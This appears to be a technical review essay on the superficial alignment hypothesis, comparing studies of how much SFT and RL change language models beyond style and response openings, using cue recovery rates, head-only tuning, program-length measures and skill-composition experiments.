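The base model did about as well without a cue in Zhang and colleagues' tests as it did with one in Wang and colleagues' tests. The prompt may be responsible, since Zhang and colleagues used a chat format and Wang and colleagues used plain text. In the chat format, the base model's most probable first token was "To" in about half of the responses, and the cues that Wang and colleagues found for this model also start with "To". The chat prompt may therefore have already produced much of the benefit that a cue could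 bring. This is conjecture, since nobody has run the cue search with the chat prompt.

The RL-trained models differ just as much. Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, Zhang and colleagues' model scored 23.0% and Wang and colleagues' 13.0%. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set and cut responses off at 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues used the larger DAPO-Math-17k set, sampled twice as many responses per step and chose the checkpoint from step 460. Half of their model's training responses eventually exceeded 3,900 tokens, so a 4,096-token limit would have cut off nearly half of all responses at that point.

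The recovery rate is the cue's gain divided by RL's gain, so a stronger RL run lowers it. On MATH-500, the cue raised Qwen3-4B's score by 16.6 points, which is 81% of the 20.5 points that RL gained in the same study. If RL had instead reached the 84.4% scored by Zhang and colleagues' model, the recovery rate would be 56%. This estimate is rough because the prompts differ.

The results for Olmo fit this explanation. Its cue recovered about half of the AIME gain of a model that Olmo's developer had trained separately, while Qwen3-14B's cue recovered all of the gain from Wang and colleagues' own shorter run. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that changes in format came first. About 86% of the growth in the internal features it tracked occurred within the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. After training seemed to have levelled off, another 2,000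 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. If RL changes the opening early and the later reasoning slowly, a cue will match a short run better than a long one.

Harder problems give a model more chances to make mistakes after a good start, and Olmo's recovery rates were lower on AIME than on MATH-500. But Qwen3-14B's cue recovered 121% and 96% on the same two AIME tests, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap. Difficulty probably matters most when RL has been strong enough to improve the later steps. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the AIME rates are quite uncertain.

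The model's size and pretraining data make some difference. The cue recovered 99% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-14B and 81% for Qwen3-4B, although Wang and colleagues trained both RL versions with the same recipe. The smaller model also needed about 100 steps of RL on top of the cue to match 300 steps of ordinary RL. Prefix-RL's results and the effect of Olmo's cue on refusals also varied by model.

Wang and colleagues limited each response to nearly 32,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues to 8,192. A tight limit could hide the benefit of an opening that leads to longer reasoning, but it also holds back the RL-trained model, whose responses averaged 6,504 tokens, so it could raise or lower the recovery rate. Olmo's cue kept its advantage on MATH-500 when Wang and colleagues shortened the responses, which suggests that the limit isn't the main reason, but they didn't report the same check for Qwen3-4B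 on AIME.

Wang and colleagues searched for the opening that worked best in the base model, while Zhang and colleagues copied the one their RL-trained model used. RL can produce an opening that suits the trained model's later reasoning but is only moderately useful to the base model. "Alright" wasn't among the 20 candidates in the cue search for Qwen3-4B, so we don't know how it would have compared with "To determine", which the search selected under one of the two prompts.

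The weaker baseline and the shorter RL run have the most support of these explanations, because both show up as large differences in the same base model's scores. To separate them, researchers could search for a cue under Zhang and colleagues' prompt and compare it with checkpoints from throughout their RL run. If the shorter run is the main reason, the recovery rate should start high and fall as training continues. If the weaker baseline is, the rate should be low even at the early checkpoints.

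## What tuning changes beyond style and openings

Prefilling and token swaps measure how much of a tuned model's gain depends on particular words in the response. Other researchers have instead limited which part of the network may change, the length of the program that adapts the model, or the number of training examples. These methods don't assume that the opening matters most.

### Changing only the final layer

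A transformer's layers turn the text so far into a vector, and a final matrix, the projection head, converts that vector into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used this division to define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates the tokens of a text to one another.

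To isolate it, they froze the base model's layers $f_b$ and trained only an addition $\Delta W$ to its head $W_b$, so that the logits at position $t$ became

$$(W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the text so far. The training signal came from the tuned model. Both models read the same text, and the loss was the KL divergence from the tuned model's next-token distribution to the modified base model's. This was meant to keep out any knowledge that the tuned model lacked.

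The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the recovery rates calculated from the published scores. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are truthful and informative, and AdvBench is a set of harmful requests.

| Model | GSM8K: base | New head | Tuned | Recovery, GSM8K | Recovery, TruthfulQA | Recovery, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% | 67% | 100% |
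| Mistral-7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 25% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen, 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 38% | 74% | 100% |

The new head also removed all toxic responses in a fourth test. Chen and colleagues' main figures, 58% for mathematics and 78% for truthfulness, cover only the two Llama models, and Mistral recovered far less in mathematics. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so the safety figures have the same weakness as those for prefilled refusals.

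With the new head, the KL divergence from the tuned model fell almost to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where it had been largest, but a gap remained at later positions. So the opening seems to be the easiest part of tuning to reproduce.

On one GSM8K problem, the new head led the base model to the right method but not the right answer. The task was to find the total cost of several dozen pastries, and without the head the base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the head, it began "To find the total cost", as the tuned model did, and correctly calculated $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. Given the tuned model's solution as context, the base model would also have written an 8 where the tuned model wrote a 6.

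The split between head and layers only roughly matches the split between style and ability. The head acts on the model's vector at every position, so tuning it can make a correct digit more likely as easily as a polite phrase, if the frozen layers already encode the digit in a simple enough form. A change inside the layers could also be purely stylistic. The head isn't especially small either. In Llama-2-7B it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million.

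Some of what the head learned carries over between models, as one would expect of style. Chen and colleagues trained a second linear map to predict, from the base model's highest logits, how tuning changed the logits. They trained it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 pair and attached it to the 13-billion-parameter base model. GSM8K accuracy rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and the most harmful answers disappeared. In another test, further fine-tuning had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%. Attaching the map lowered it to 8%, while URIAL's prompt lowered it only to 93%.

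### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure superficiality by length. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model's weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $P$ is a computer program that can use the pretrained model, and $\operatorname{len}(P)$ is the program's length in bits, not counting the model's weights. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot program length against score rather than setting a cutoff for what counts as short.

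No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they built short programs and treated the length of each as an upper bound. The programs were of three kinds:

- A **prompt program** stores a few worked examples in compressed form and places them before each question.
- A **data program** stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers.
- A **weight program** stores a small set of trained weights, such as a LoRA adapter.

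The model itself compresses the text. A text to which it gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so examples that are likely under the model take few bits. The count excludes software libraries and all the work of finding the program, which could involve training on hundreds of thousands of examples.

Without adaptation, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo-3-32B, to 72.2%. Raising it further to 78.4% took 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as much. Of the 4,358 bits, the Python script took up between 2,832 and 3,704, depending on the method, which leaves at most about 1,500 for the examples. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo-3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, another measure of overlap with a reference.

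Base models needed much longer programs than their post-trained versions to reach their best scores. Olmo-3-7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 67.6%, and 3.1 megabytes to reach 68.5% on IFEval, which tests instructions that can be checked automatically, such as avoiding commas. SmolLM3-3B needed 6.2 gigabytes on GSM8K, roughly the size of a complete new set of weights. In the post-trained versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little further difference.

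The hypothesis predicts this if post-training mainly makes existing ability easy to reach. But post-training also raised the best score any program achieved. For SmolLM3, it rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Retraining all of the base model's weights on up to 395,000 maths examples had not produced scores that high.

The comparison doesn't clearly show what post-training contributed, for two reasons. First, the developers had included training material for both benchmarks in the post-training data. Second, in most of these experiments the "pretrained" model is a checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage. If that is true here too, the difference also includes the effect of the later pretraining stages, which for SmolLM3 added 3.2 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues' experiments with "chicken" showed how much such mid-training data can matter.

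Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to Chen and colleagues' definition because they see no reason to restrict superficiality to what a linear layer can express. When they trained only the head of Olmo-3-7B on GSM8K, the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. In the maths results in the table above, the part of the gain that the head didn't capture might still take very few bits to bring out in some other way, so it isn't necessarily new ability.

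### Style settles early, accuracy keeps rising

An older objection is that accuracy keeps improving as the number of examples grows. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) applied SFT to Llama and Mistral base models with steadily larger data sets. Accuracy grew roughly as a power law, $D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each curve. They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

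They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 of GSM8K's own training problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%. A preference judge can thus favor chat style even when the other model is three times as accurate, which is a reason to distrust recovery rates based on win rates.

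Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a model can have most of what a task requires and still need a lot of data to reach its highest score. The power law also can't show whether SFT taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable, because both would raise accuracy in the same way.

Factual knowledge is a cleaner test, since a model can't have learned in pretraining about events that hadn't happened yet. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ends. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one requiring a further step, such as who that artist's father is. The tuned model in the table was tuned on multi-step questions but given no newer information.

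| Source of the new facts | Base: direct | Base: further step | Tuned: direct | Tuned: further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event stated in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning clearly added facts, but it trained on the direct questions, so the questions that require a further step are a fairer test. The tuned model's advantage is harder to interpret. The base model answered only 49% of the direct questions even when the prompt stated the event, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer that was in the prompt. Some of the tuned model's apparent advantage in learning may therefore come from being better at answering questions.

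### Disagreement that doesn't fade

Lin and colleagues found that chat and base models agree increasingly often as a response goes on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* repeated the comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and several 1.5-billion-parameter models, all given the large model's responses as input. The share of positions where the large model and a small base or instruction-tuned model had different top tokens first fell to about 20%, then rose to about 30% and stayed there.

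Model size alone doesn't explain this, because a small *reasoning* model disagreed with the large one much less from the start. The disagreements were concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, with words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The rate fell from about 40% there to 15% a few tokens later. These words look stylistic, but the reasoning model keeps using them, and a small model without reasoning training keeps failing to predict them.

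In the same study, the large model wrote the first paragraph and at least the first 15 tokens of every sentence, and a small model finished the sentences. On AIME 2024, this setup scored 20.0% with either a small instruction-tuned model or a small untuned base model, and 66.7% with a small reasoning model, the same as the large model alone. The large model wrote about 60% to two-thirds of the tokens in all three cases, so much of the difference must come from what the small models wrote.

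That is evidence that reasoning training improves continuations as well as the points where a new thought begins, but the test is too small to be conclusive. DeepSeek also built the small reasoning model on a base model with extra pretraining in mathematics, so some of its advantage may come from that pretraining.

### Skills that reinforcement learning adds

If RL only sharpened the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened distribution should work as well as RL. Zhang and colleagues tested this by approximately sampling whole responses in proportion to $p_{\text{base}}(r \mid x)^4$. On MATH-500, this scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, but all three models remained about 8 to 12 points behind both RL and sparse replacement from the RL model. On AIME, it brought no consistent gain. However, the sampler had trouble with long responses, and the share without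 a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so a better sampler or a higher length limit might improve the results.

RL has a limit of its own, which follows from GRPO's formula. When every sampled response to a problem fails, each reward equals the group's mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in three steps:

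1. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find the ones that the model solved rarely or never.
2. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of those problems.
3. They ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

Cai and colleagues repeated this for three rounds, for a total of about 60 worked solutions. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the starting model, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. By their count, the models trained with the new method solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had left unsolved after 256 attempts, but failed to solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

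A handful of examples may thus have helped the models acquire an ability they barely had before, but the results should be read with caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the reported count is 86. The starting scores are also strangely low. Qwen3-8B solved 12.2% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' smaller Qwen3-4B base model solved 61.6% of four years of AIME problems in the same number of attempts. If the starting models often ran out of space or gave no readable answer, some of the "new" solutions reflect better-formed responses rather than new ability.

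Controlled tasks avoid this problem, because researchers can choose which skills a model has before RL. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to carry out each step of a solution and whether it ever samples a complete solution. If the model does both, RL mainly makes correct solutions more frequent. In Qu's tests with three small language models, RL failed when the models knew the steps but never put them together, because there was no success to reward. After a modest amount of supervised training on combined problems, RL produced large gains.

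*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same with chains of algebra problems. After SFT that included two-part chains, RL substantially improved performance on chains of three to five parts. When SFT left out the two-part chains, RL brought no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that RL produces new skills only if the model already has the component skills.

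The evidence on how readily RL combines skills is mixed. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately, and RL then taught them to compute $f(g(x))$. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL often raised accuracy on separate maths skills above 69%, but the models nearly always failed to generalise to problems that required combining two of them. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

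Where RL extends a model to longer chains, a better opening alone is unlikely to achieve the same result. If the base model almost never completes a five-part chain from any opening, changing how likely it is to use each opening will barely help.

### Few examples, few bits, few tokens, early tokens

People who call tuning superficial may mean that it needs few training examples, adds few bits of information, changes few tokens, or changes mainly the early tokens. LIMA is evidence about the number of examples, the 545-byte program about the number of bits, Lin and colleagues' token ranks about the number of tokens changed, and Olmo's two-token cue about the early tokens. People often present these claims together as support for one hypothesis, but none of them implies another.

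Tuning on only a few examples can change more than a response's style and opening. If someone trains a model on one long string of random characters until it recites the string in reply to anything, that single example takes many bits to store and changes tokens throughout the response. In a more realistic case, Qi and colleagues used 256 safety examples to teach a model to refuse even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer.

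A change that takes few bits to describe can still affect a whole response. One line of code can reverse the letters of every word, which changes nearly all the tokens, including late ones. Always answering in German is a weaker example, because a base model tends to carry on in German once the response has started that way. A short program may also depend on a great deal of data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the size of an adapter's weights, but they trained their maths adapters on the full set of 395,000 examples.

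Correcting even a few tokens can require a general skill. In the pastry problem, the wrong total differs from the right one by a single digit near the end of the solution. Getting such digits right in general requires being able to add, and a model may not be able to learn this from a few examples or a few bits. The changed tokens needn't come early either. Zhang and colleagues' sparse replacements, spread over the whole response, recovered far more of RL's gain on AIME than replacing the opening word did.

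When a model answers a question about last week's news in one word, only the first token or so of its response has changed. But each new fact still requires additional information, from its own training example or some other source. The "early" part of a response can also be long. Truncated DPO used the first half of each response, which may be hundreds of tokens.
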